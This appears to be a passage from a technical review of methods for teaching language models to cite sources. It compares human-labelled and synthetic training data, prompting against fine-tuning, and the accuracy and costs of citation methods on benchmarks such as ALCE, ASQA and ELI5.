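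SynQA did as well or better on the other datasets. Its lead is small on single questions, and the two are tied on CoQA, although the paper describes SynQA as consistently ahead on unfamiliar data. The lead on QuAC's dialogues is very large, at 91.3% against 69.0%, but mostly because SynQA's training data include conversations, while SQuAD and HotpotQA have none. QuAC and CoQA have their own training sets, which the team left out so that every dialogue test would be unfamiliar. The result shows that a model can quickly supply a kind of example missing from the human-marked data, but not that it marks evidence better than people do.

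A model trained on human labels from one dataset can also learn habits that don't suit another. A model trained only on HotpotQA found 87.3% of the evidence in SQuAD, but fewer than half of the sentences it picked were correct, probably because it had learned to look for several when one was enough. A model trained only on SQuAD had the opposite problem and found 20.0% of the evidence in HotpotQA. Training on both datasets fixed most of this.

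Repeating the human-marked examples helped on HotpotQA but hurt almost everywhere else. On QuAC dialogues, F1 fell by 18 points. A pipeline can avoid this by writing new examples, and SynQA's scores on single questions rose steadily as the number of examples grew from 130,000 to a million. Part of SynQA's performance therefore comes from its size, and it would have scored lower with only as many distinct examples as the human-marked sets contain.

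### Mixing the two, and marking existing answers

Training on a mixture of SynQA and human-labelled data gave results close to the best on all eight tests, and clearly the best on single questions from unfamiliar datasets. Adding the human labels to SynQA raised recall on HotpotQA from 69.4% to 82.4%, with almost no loss of precision. On dialogues they added little, and the score on OR-QuAC fell slightly. So the human labels helped most where the synthetic examples had a specific weakness, in this case incomplete evidence.

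The column of machine marks is the study's closest approach to a controlled test. Several language models saw the human-written questions and answers from SQuAD and HotpotQA, but not the human marks, and a majority vote among them decided which sentences were evidence. The student model, texts, questions and answers were the same as in the first column, so only the source of the marks differed. The student scored higher when trained on human marks, by 5 points on SQuAD, 30 on HotpotQA, 14 on QuAC and 13 on CoQA.

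The likely reason is that the models were poor at marking evidence. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, voting together, scored 53.2% on HotpotQA, about the same as the student trained on machine marks. A larger labeller might not have helped, since Llama 70B scored 52.5%. The sentences it picked were usually right, but it found only 37.5% of the evidence. Yet when the same Llama model wrote questions for evidence that the pipeline had already chosen, a much smaller student trained on that data scored 78.2%. The Greek pipeline likewise chooses the source before the model writes its answer. The comparison suggests that a model is better at writing text to fit known evidence than at finding evidence for existing text.

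Llama 70B, with no fine-tuning, beat the student model trained on SynQA data by about 5 points on CoQA in both forms. CoQA draws on children's stories, novels, school exams and news, while SynQA's examples come only from Wikipedia.

The team also tested whether highlighting evidence helps people. Twelve participants judged whether answers were correct with no highlights, with highlights from the untrained 1-billion-parameter model, and with highlights from the SynQA model. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour one condition.

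| Highlights | Average time per answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| SynQA model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

SynQA's highlights saved about 23 seconds per answer, but the 2.3-point lead in accuracy means little with only 12 participants. Accuracy was lower with the untrained model's highlights, which suggests that bad evidence may be worse than none. Nobody in the study saw highlights from a model trained on human-labelled data, so it can't show which kind of training data serves readers better.

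### What people did in the human-labelled datasets

Whole cited answers are harder to collect than marks, and the best-known collections use a language model for at least part of the writing. In Hagrid, a model wrote answers from given passages, and people judged whether each answer was informative and supported. In ExpertQA, specialists asked questions from their own fields, then judged and corrected the answers AI systems gave. In EVIGSE, people checked the citations in answers from AI search engines.

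Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, combined the three datasets for a method called APO. After cleaning, they had 6,330 examples, with 3,508 from EVIGSE, 1,916 from Hagrid and 906 from ExpertQA. Later work calls this human-labelled data, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that people wrote the answers. Li and colleagues credit "human experts or powerful LLMs" with the annotation. They removed examples with missing or duplicated sources, but don't describe using the human judgements to remove badly supported answers.

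These examples also leave many sentences without a citation. They average 4.7 statements and 3.4 citations each, so if the second figure counts every marker, at least 28% of the statements have none. Some of those sentences may need no source, but ALCE's citation recall gives all of them a score of 0, so a student model that copies the pattern will lose points. APO compensates for missing citations after the model finishes an answer. A program works backwards through the answer and gives each sentence without a citation the citations of the next sentence that has any.

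That rule improves the score only when the neighbouring source happens to support both sentences. It also shows why good human judgements don't automatically make good training data. These datasets were built to evaluate search engines and language models, not to provide examples of the citation style that scores well on ALCE.

### START against APO

APO starts with two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the 6,330 human-labelled examples. It then applies preference optimization with 95,263 synthetic pairs, about 15 times as many. For each pair, the model writes a good sentence from relevant documents and a bad one. It writes the bad one either from irrelevant documents or by following an instruction to make a particular mistake, such as inventing a fact, mixing up two sources or leaving out a key point. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model labels which documents are relevant and which sentences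 they support.

Huang and colleagues compared their method, START, with APO on the same base model, Llama-2-13B. The next table also includes results for APO's first stage, which used only the human-labelled examples, and for the models they trained on answers from two stronger models. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, citation F1 | StrategyQA, citation F1 |
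|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled examples only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 30.4 |
| Answers from Llama-3-70B | 41.1 | 56.9 | 12.9 | 26.8 | 29.5 |
| Answers from Mixtral | 40.3 | 64.2 | 13.8 | 34.6 | 43.1 |
| START without preference pairs | 40.7 | 57.0 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 32.4 |
| APO, complete | 40.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 | 39.6 |
| START, complete | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

The complete version of START beats APO's citation F1 by 9 points on ASQA, 19 on StrategyQA and 40 on ELI5. The two methods differ in almost everything except the base model, and several of the differences favour START, so these gaps don't show that a model's own answers are better training data than human-labelled ones.

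Most importantly, START chose its training answers with the same TRUE checker that scored the results, while APO used Self-RAG to make its pairs. Rejection sampling in the ALCE study suggests that such overlap inflates scores by only a few points, far too little to explain START's 40-point lead, though three rounds of training could inflate them more. People rated answers from START and four other systems, but not APO.

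START and APO also trained on different questions. START used 5,000 questions in the style of ELI5, the dataset where its lead is largest. APO's pairs included 2,333 questions from ASQA's training set, and leaving them out lowered its ASQA citation F1 from 71.2% to 69.4%.

Huang and colleagues took APO's scores from Li and colleagues' paper instead of running the method again. Li and colleagues name a single retriever, GTR, which matches passages by meaning, while Huang and colleagues used a keyword search to find START's ELI5 passages, so the two models may have been given different passages on ELI5. When generating answers, APO also nearly always chose the most probable word, while START's sampling allowed much more variation.

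The upper rows of the table allow a fairer comparison of the data, because none of these four models had preference training. The human-labelled and distilled sets are also similar in size, with 6,330 examples and answers to at most 5,000 questions respectively. On ASQA, the model trained on human-labelled examples had nearly the same citation F1 as the one trained on Mixtral's answers and a higher score than the one trained on Llama-3-70B's, although its answers were about four points less correct. On ELI5, the models trained on the distilled sets cited clearly better, and correctness was about equal. Even after three rounds, START without its preference pairs cited less well on ASQA than the model trained only on human-labelled examples.

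This comparison is still flawed because it combines results from two papers, the training questions differ, and all the scores come from TRUE. But it suggests that START's large lead comes mainly from its preference stage, and that roughly 5,000 examples from a good teacher are about as useful as 6,330 human-labelled ones.

### What happened when APO added synthetic data

APO also combines the two kinds of data, training on human-labelled examples first and then on synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs raised citation F1 by an average of 8 points across the three test sets, and correctness on ASQA rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Removing the pairs with invented facts hurt citations most, lowering citation F1 on ASQA by about four points.

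Li and colleagues then tried ordinary fine-tuning on only the better sentence from each pair. On ELI5, citation F1 rose from 18.2% to 32.5%, higher than with the complete method, but correctness fell from 13.0% to 10.6%. On ASQA, correctness dropped by almost eight points and citation F1 by two. The synthetic sentences came from a model told to stick closely to its documents, so training on them directly probably taught the fine-tuned model to do the same at the expense of answering the question. START and CaLF had similar problems on ELI5.

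APO returns to the human-labelled examples at regular intervals during preference training to limit this kind of drift. It's the only method here that uses human-labelled answers to steady a model as it learns from synthetic ones. Li and colleagues didn't test a version without this step, so it's unclear how much it helped.

### Can filters replace human quality control?

People are useful partly because they catch bad examples. Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested how well automatic filters could do this in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*. They made the SynSciQA datasets that C2-Cite later used. GPT-3.5 wrote about three-quarters of the data and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

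The models listed more than 100 scientific topics, wrote 25 questions on each and wrote three relevant source paragraphs for every question. Each training input combined a question with zero to three of its relevant paragraphs and three to six irrelevant ones. Including questions with no relevant source taught the student when to decline. A model then answered each question, placing exactly one citation at the end of each sentence.

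Because the pipeline had written the paragraphs, it knew which were relevant. The first filter removed any answer that cited an irrelevant paragraph, cited nothing when a relevant one was available, or cited something when there was none. The second required a perfect score on this measure:

attributability = sentences that their cited source supports ÷ all sentences

A sentence with a missing or badly formatted citation counted as unsupported. Two versions of the AttrScore checker had to agree that a source supported a sentence. Of 2,143 original examples, 1,386 passed the first filter and 669 (31%) passed both.

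People then checked 300 sentences from the final set against their sources. Both annotators found support for 94%, both found a clear lack of support for 2%, and the other 4% were undecided. Huang and colleagues used answers from AI search engines for FRONT, and people judged 73% of the statements in them fully supported by their citations. Filtered synthetic data can therefore be cleaner than real answers that people have only labelled, though artificial paragraphs are also easier to cite than web pages.

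The team next fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat and Zephyr-7B, a model based on Mistral. To separate the effects of data quality and quantity, they drew random samples of 669 examples from the two larger sets and compared them with the 669 that had passed both filters. They tested the models on new synthetic questions and on three sets built from real sources, including company sustainability reports and climate reports.

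| Change in the training data | Effect on attributability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 669 to 2,143 unfiltered examples | No significant gain | 0.32 |
| 669 to 1,386 examples that passed the first filter | No significant gain | 0.87 |
| Unfiltered to passing the first filter, 669 each | Significant gain | 0.003 |
| Passing the first filter to passing both, 669 each | Significant gain | 0.00006 |

Raising the quality of the training data improved the models, but adding more data of the same quality didn't. In the later C2-Cite experiments, ordinary fine-tuning also worked best on the smallest and cleanest version of the data. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored only 25.0% for attributability on the synthetic questions, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4. After training on the cleanest version, the models matched or beat GPT-4 on the synthetic questions and on real search-engine questions, and scored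 close to GPT-3.5 on the other two sets.

The finding about quantity may not conflict with SynQA, where more data kept helping, because the two studies tested very different amounts. Schimanski and colleagues compared sets of 669 to 2,143 examples, too narrow a range to reveal a slow improvement, while SynQA went from 130,000 to a million. SynQA's student model was also much smaller and had to learn to search a text for evidence, whereas Llama-2-13B-chat could already write answers from sources and mostly needed to learn a strict format.

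The AttrScore models both filtered the data and scored the results, so these gains may be somewhat inflated. In a sample of answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings and 0.92 with GPT-4's. A correlation of 0.82 is good, but a checker that was consistently too lenient could also reach it, because correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

None of the training data in this study came from people, so it can't show whether 669 human-written answers would have done better than 669 filtered model-written ones. The results do show that comparing human-labelled data with unfiltered synthetic data would be unfair to the synthetic data, because a filter that takes few resources improves the result so much.

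Synthetic data could also replace some human-labelled data in choosing when to stop training. The models' scores on synthetic questions were closely correlated with their scores on real ones (0.91 to 0.99). A developer could therefore use synthetic scores to pick the best version of a model, but not to predict how well it will do on real questions, because the synthetic scores were much higher.

### Equal-size comparisons in other tasks

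Studies from 2025 compared the two kinds of data more directly, but they didn't score citations. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned small models on existing datasets and on the same amount of synthetic data, and found large gains from the synthetic data on every dataset. Replacing only the answers also gave a large gain, which the paper attributes to better formatting and more careful written reasoning in the synthetic answers. On a puzzle in which the model must make 24 from four numbers, writing new questions as well as new answers worked slightly worse than replacing only the answers.

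If synthetic answers do better because they show their reasoning in a tidy form, their advantage may shrink when people write answers in that form too. It may also shrink on tasks such as citation, which depend on matching a claim to a source.

*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) is closer to citation, because its models used retrieved passages to answer customers' questions about products. Some were trained on answers from crowdworkers, others on answers written by Llama-3 and GPT-4o. The models trained on synthetic answers could beat those trained on crowdworkers' answers on factual accuracy and overall quality. The paper suggests that crowdworkers' answers vary more and contain more noise, while synthetic ones stay close to the passages.

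*Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025) found that training on the original dataset worked best when the model received the correct documents with the question, which is the situation most like citation. Synthetic data was better for teaching the content of technical documentation. Llama-3-8B's BERTScore was 0.843 after training on synthetic data, compared with 0.831 for the original dataset, and Mistral-7B showed a slightly larger gain.

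In citation research, the CaLF experiments on Hagrid come nearest to a direct comparison. Fine-tuning on the 335 Hagrid answers that people had approved gave a much lower citation F1 than training on CaLF's filtered answers to Hagrid questions, but CaLF also used a different loss and repeated its training over several rounds. People wrote the cited answers used as WebGPT's demonstrations, but Nakano and colleagues didn't train the same model on an equal number of model-written ones. Neither study trains the same model in the same way on equal numbers of human-written and model-written cited answers and then has people score the results.

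### What human labels still supply

Synthetic data falls short of human-labelled data most clearly on partial support, where a passage proves only part of a claim. Automatic filters in these pipelines mostly accept or reject a whole sentence, so the student model sees few examples that distinguish partial from full support. SynQA's evidence is also all or nothing, because the question is supposed to need every sentence the model received. Human judgements of search engines' citations include a middle grade, and FRONT's classifier learned to recognise partial support from those judgements.

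In the product study, synthetic questions were also more alike than crowdworkers' questions and more predictable to Llama-3. A model trained only on synthetic questions may therefore get little practice with the odd or badly worded ones that real users ask. Developers can easily avoid this by using real questions and having a model write only the answers, as AGREE and FRONT did.

Specialist subjects cause problems for both kinds of data. HotpotQA uses hand-picked articles because crowdworkers couldn't write good questions about highly specialised ones, such as the article on IPv4. SynQA has no such restriction, since Llama can write a question about any article. But automatic checkers are worst at judging whether a passage supports a claim when the subject is technical, as Ding and colleagues found on ExpertQA. Synthetic data in these fields is therefore easy to produce but hard to filter,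 so experts are probably more useful judging model-written answers than writing new ones.

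## Is training still worth it when strong models can simply be prompted to cite?

Training on cited answers takes hundreds or thousands of examples, whether people or models write them. Prompting takes a few at most, because the developer puts instructions in the model's input and doesn't change its parameters. Most of the trained models described so far cited better than prompted ones, but the prompted model was often a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Current models are far stronger, so those comparisons may no longer hold.

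### Instructions and a few examples

The simplest method Gao and colleagues tested for ALCE gives the model an instruction to answer with citations, two worked examples, the retrieved passages and the question. They also tried more elaborate prompts with ChatGPT. Replacing five full passages with summaries of ten raised correctness on ASQA from 40.4% to 43.3%, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9% because summaries lose detail. When the model searched for passages while it wrote, citation recall fell to 58.3% and correctness to 32.4%. The model struggled to think of detailed searches before it had seen any text. The simple prompt came close to the best result overall.

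Search quality limited how well every prompt worked. The top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers that ASQA expects, and ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%. Better prompting or training can close some of that gap, but neither lets a model cite a passage that the search missed.

For their work on FRONT, Huang and colleagues repeated the prompting tests with a later version of ChatGPT, so its scores differ slightly from ALCE's. The table gives citation F1 in percent. In the columns marked "afterwards", the model answered from memory and a search program then added the citations. A dash means the team reported no score for that combination.

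| Model | ASQA, prompted | ASQA, afterwards | ELI5, prompted | ELI5, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.2 | 27.1 | 48.2 | 14.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 62.5 | 24.5 | 48.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 60.7 | 24.5 | 36.6 | 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.2 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 53.7 | – | 17.4 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, base version | 17.6 | – | 4.5 | – |

Plain fine-tuning on ChatGPT's filtered answers raised the base Llama-2-7B to 65.6% on ASQA and 41.2% on ELI5. That closed about 90% of its gap to ChatGPT on ASQA and 84% on ELI5.

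The base version is a weak starting point, though, because its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. The chat version, which has had that training, reached 53.7% on ASQA with a prompt. Citation training adds 12 points over that score, instead of 48 over the base version's. On ELI5, prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct beat the fine-tuned Llama, but the complete FRONT method beat them both, at 56.9%.

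Prompted scores also vary a lot between studies. In their work on CaLF, Aly and colleagues measured a citation F1 of 22.3% for prompted Mistral-Instruct on ASQA, 40 points below the score in the table. The two teams may have used different versions of the model as well as different prompts. CaLF raised the score to 76.2%, which is 54 points above their own prompted baseline and 14 above the one in the table. A developer should therefore work on the prompt before deciding whether to train.

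A fine-tuned model can even cite worse than the same model given only a prompt. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, in their work on C2-Cite. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over ALCE's three test sets.

| Method | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Prompt with short extracts from the passages | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best SynSciQA data | 32.8 | 22.1 |
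| FRONT | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C2-Cite, best SynSciQA data | 53.2 | 24.3 |

Plain fine-tuning scored below the simple prompt on average, even with the best data. The prompt with extracts nearly matched FRONT's citation quality, but correctness fell by almost half. With ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, shorter passages improved the answers slightly but made the citations worse. The main advantage of the better training methods in this test was that they improved citations while largely preserving the content of the answers.

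### Adding citations afterwards

Answering from memory can produce better content than answering from passages. In the ALCE tests on ELI5, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the key claims from memory and 12.0% with passages. Gao and colleagues read the answers and found that irrelevant passages distracted the model. But the answers from memory were often correct without resembling any passage, so the search program found little to cite. Their citation recall on ELI5 was 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for answers written with passages.

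In Huang and colleagues' test, adding citations after the answer was written scored below prompting for all three models with scores for both methods. It can still work better for a model that barely cites when prompted. In the AGREE experiments, Ye and colleagues used the TRUE checker to add citations to Llama-2-13B's lists of answers on QAMPARI. Citation recall was 28.9%, compared with 10.2% for the prompted model and 40.4% for the tuned model.

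Having the checker add citations after the model answers works badly on private documents, because the model has no memory of them. On the Enterprise questions, text-bison's recall was 20.1% with this method, 30.2% with a prompt and 55.8% after tuning.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, favoured adding citations after writing. It tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the citations against a reference list. On ALCE, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, while the most elaborate method for citing during writing included 37%. On FEVER, citing during writing was far more precise but covered only 27% of the reference citations, compared with 74% for citing afterwards.

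Two experts also rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.87). On average, they found every claim backed by its sources in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of the outputs with citations generated during writing. They found citations that were invented or outside the reference set in 37% and 41%, respectively. These averages mix very different methods, including some that had no retrieved text. Retrieval mattered more than the timing of the citations, and it raised the citation score on FEVER from 27% to 77% for methods that cite while writing.

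The disagreement with ALCE comes partly from differences in method. ALCE's version attaches the closest passage without checking it, while the most elaborate method in the later comparison searches again for each statement and verifies the result. Yu and colleagues tested what appears to be that method, and it did worse than a simple prompt on ASQA (35.2% against 57.9%) and ELI5, but better on QAMPARI. They scored support with TRUE instead of a reference list, so neither result shows which approach is better.

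### Asking the model to revise

Prompting a model to check and correct its own citations can make them worse. Yu and colleagues tested a method in which Llama-3-8B repeatedly evaluated and rewrote its own answer. Citation F1 fell from 57.9% to 42.2% on ASQA and from 34.3% to 12.8% on ELI5, but rose from 14.3% to 23.1% on QAMPARI.

To revise a citation well, a model has to notice when the source does not support the claim, which is difficult for much larger models too. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.75 on factual support. The test was deliberately hard, and only 18.4% of its claims were supported.

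An outside checker can take over that judgement. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that verifies citations with TRUE. Across five models, its citation F1 on ELI5 averaged 11.41% above the best competing method, and it gave the most correct answers on ASQA. On ELI5, however, its answers were less correct than those of the stronger competitors, the same loss that training with a checker caused in START. TRUE is also the usual scorer for these test sets, so if it scored this comparison, the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

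### How current models cite when prompted

Many recent papers still compare trained models with the prompted models of 2023. For example, the ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores in FineRef (Peng et al., February 2026) match those from ALCE's first tests. Old baselines persist partly because researchers have few benchmarks in common. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists only two benchmarks used in more than one study, including ALCE, which was used nine times.

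*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested newer models on questions about single scientific papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 6,211 questions about 494 papers in eight fields, along with the passages that would support each answer. Some questions ask for a fact, some need evidence from distant sections, and some contain a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none.

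Each model answered the same 100 questions and had to quote a passage for each claim. Precision is the share of citations that match an expected passage, and coverage is the share of the required sections that the model cited. Quotation accuracy is the share of quotations that a program found in the paper. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Quotation accuracy | Seconds per question |
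|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 90.2 | 83.4 | 12.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.4 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.9 | 87.6 | 80.9 | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 91.3 | 83.5 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 2.9 |

All eight models answered well, averaging between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 for factual accuracy as judged by another model. Their citations were much less reliable. The program failed to find between 16% and 30% of the quotations in the papers. Some of those were probably genuine, because extracting text from a PDF can garble it, although the program allows for common errors such as split words. Questions that needed several sections were the hardest, with quotation accuracy between 44.4% and 82.1%.

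The results favour Gemini in at least one respect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the passages that models were expected to cite, and the two Gemini models scored highest on coverage. A model that cited equally good evidence elsewhere in the paper would lose points. The test also doesn't check whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it.

On questions with a false premise, a model scored 1 if it declined to answer or if all its quotations were real, so it could accept the premise and still get full marks. The best models scored 0.870 and the two Claude models 0.739. These scores fit a sample of 23 questions, which would make the gap only three questions.

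The results were less encouraging in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with pipelines that filter the retrieved documents and correct the citations. The two models did better on the competition's official measures, but GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 on the paper's own measure of citation faithfulness. The paper concluded that both models had answered mainly from memory when the retrieved text was poor.

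That conclusion may be too strong. The team scored faithfulness with RAGAS, which rejected 70% of supported claims when Goo and colleagues tested it on SciFact, so even good citations could get a low score. The team's test also had only 47 questions. In both 2026 tests, a strong prompted model answered well but cited imperfectly, though neither test gives a reliable rate of unsupported claims.

### Trained small models against newer models

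*ATTRICITE* compares a trained small model with newer prompted ones at finding the paper that a text originally cited, which tests search and selection but not writing. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-20b (49.7%). Training raised Qwen3's accuracy to 59.8%, while GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7% without this training. A current small model can thus do fairly well untrained, but training closed most of its gap to a stronger commercial model.

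*ATTRICITE* also measures searching for the right paper separately from choosing it. The small untrained model found the right paper in 58.6% of its searches and, when it had found it, chose it 84.2% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 70.9% and 89.8%. If the small model had matched GPT-5.4-mini only in searching, its accuracy would have been 59.7%, so about 10 of the 14 points between the two models' accuracies came from searching. A developer might get part of that gain by improving the search program, without training the model.

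The gains from training are much larger for even smaller models. In *CAGE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They argue that a model that writes and cites at the same time has too many choices. With five documents, a claim can cite any of 31 combinations, so four claims allow 31⁴, or 923,521, sets of citations.

Their system therefore splits the work between two trained models. One reads the documents and writes a map that lists each point the answer can make and the documents that support it. The other turns the map into sentences with those citations. If the documents support no point, the system declines to answer. For training, a language model wrote the maps and answers and a language model checked them, which left about 7,800 examples for the first model and 2,300 for the second.

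The table gives their citation score, which differs from ALCE's because many of the questions have no answer in the documents.

| Model and method | ASQA | ExpertQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, prompted | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 billion, citations added afterwards | 8.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 billion, CAGE | 70.5 | 64.1 | 42.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, prompted | 6.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
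| 1.5 billion, citations added afterwards | 15.4 | 16.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 billion, CAGE | 80.7 | 77.3 | 43.1 |

The untrained models almost never cited correctly, so prompting was not a realistic option. These models date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size may cite better before training.

### What each approach costs

Ye and colleagues counted the tokens that each method processed per question, on average, in the AGREE experiments.

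| Method | Tokens through the answering model | Tokens through the TRUE checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 2,800 | None |
| Answer from memory, checker adds citations | 360 | 3,520 |
| Tuned model, one answer | 1,210 | None |
| Tuned model with repeated search, four answers | 4,840 | None |

The tuned model processed 57% fewer tokens than the prompted one because it needed no worked examples. Answering from memory takes little compute only if the checker is left out, since the checker has 11 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama-2-13B.

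Training saves tokens overall only if the tuned model answers enough questions to make up for the tokens used in training. AGREE's data took 18,000 answers, four for each of 4,500 questions. If each answer took about 1,210 tokens to write and 3,520 to check, the data used about 85 million tokens. At 1,590 tokens saved per question, the tuned model would need to answer about 54,000 questions to make up for that. A busy service might reach that number in a day, while an internal tool that handles 100 questions a day would need about a year and a half. This rough estimate leaves out the fine-tuning itself and the engineers' time. The developer also has to repeat the training whenever they move to a newer base model.

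How much computation training saves depends on whether the prompt needs worked examples, which lengthen the input. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that including at least one example improved the results. If a current model can cite from an instruction alone, its input is about as long as the tuned model's, so a tuned model of the same size saves almost nothing. Training would then save computation only if it allowed a smaller model to do the job, because a smaller model uses less per token.

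Speed depends on hardware as well as model size. In the ResearchQA test, GLM-4.7 answered in about a third of the time Gemini 3.1 Pro took, but it ran on specialised chips from Cerebras. Yu and colleagues found that C2-Cite handled more questions per second than the best prompting method when both used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

### Where training still pays

The case for training is strongest for very small models, such as those that have to run on a laptop or phone. Prompting hardly works on them, and the CAGE results show gains of more than 60 points from training on two of the three test sets. Training also makes sense for a service that answers very large numbers of questions, if a small model's answers are good enough for its users.

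Privacy is a weaker reason to train a model than it was in 2023. A company that can't send its documents to an outside provider can run GLM-4.7 or gpt-oss-120b on its own servers, since both models' parameters are public. In the ResearchQA test, GLM-4.7's quotations were almost as accurate as the best commercial model's. But these models need powerful hardware, and a tuned model with 8 or 13 billion parameters is much cheaper to host.

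Training can also produce a helper for a stronger model. Yan and colleagues report that their maps improved the citations of commercial models that they could not retrain. SynQA's 1-billion-parameter model, which only picks out evidence, did this better than a prompted Llama 70B on HotpotQA, but not on CoQA. A developer could combine such a helper with a stronger prompted model and keep that model's answers.

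The benefit of training is least clear for current models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. C2-Cite raised Llama-3-8B's average citation F1 by 18 points over a simple prompt, but only by about 5 over the best prompt, with the TRUE model scoring the citations in both comparisons. Newer models probably cite better before training and so have less to gain from it. Human ratings would help show whether this is so, but those comparing prompting with other methods cover older models, such as the version of ChatGPT that came close behind START and the Llama-3.1-8B that Saxena and colleagues tested. The 2026 scores for leading models come from programs and model judges.
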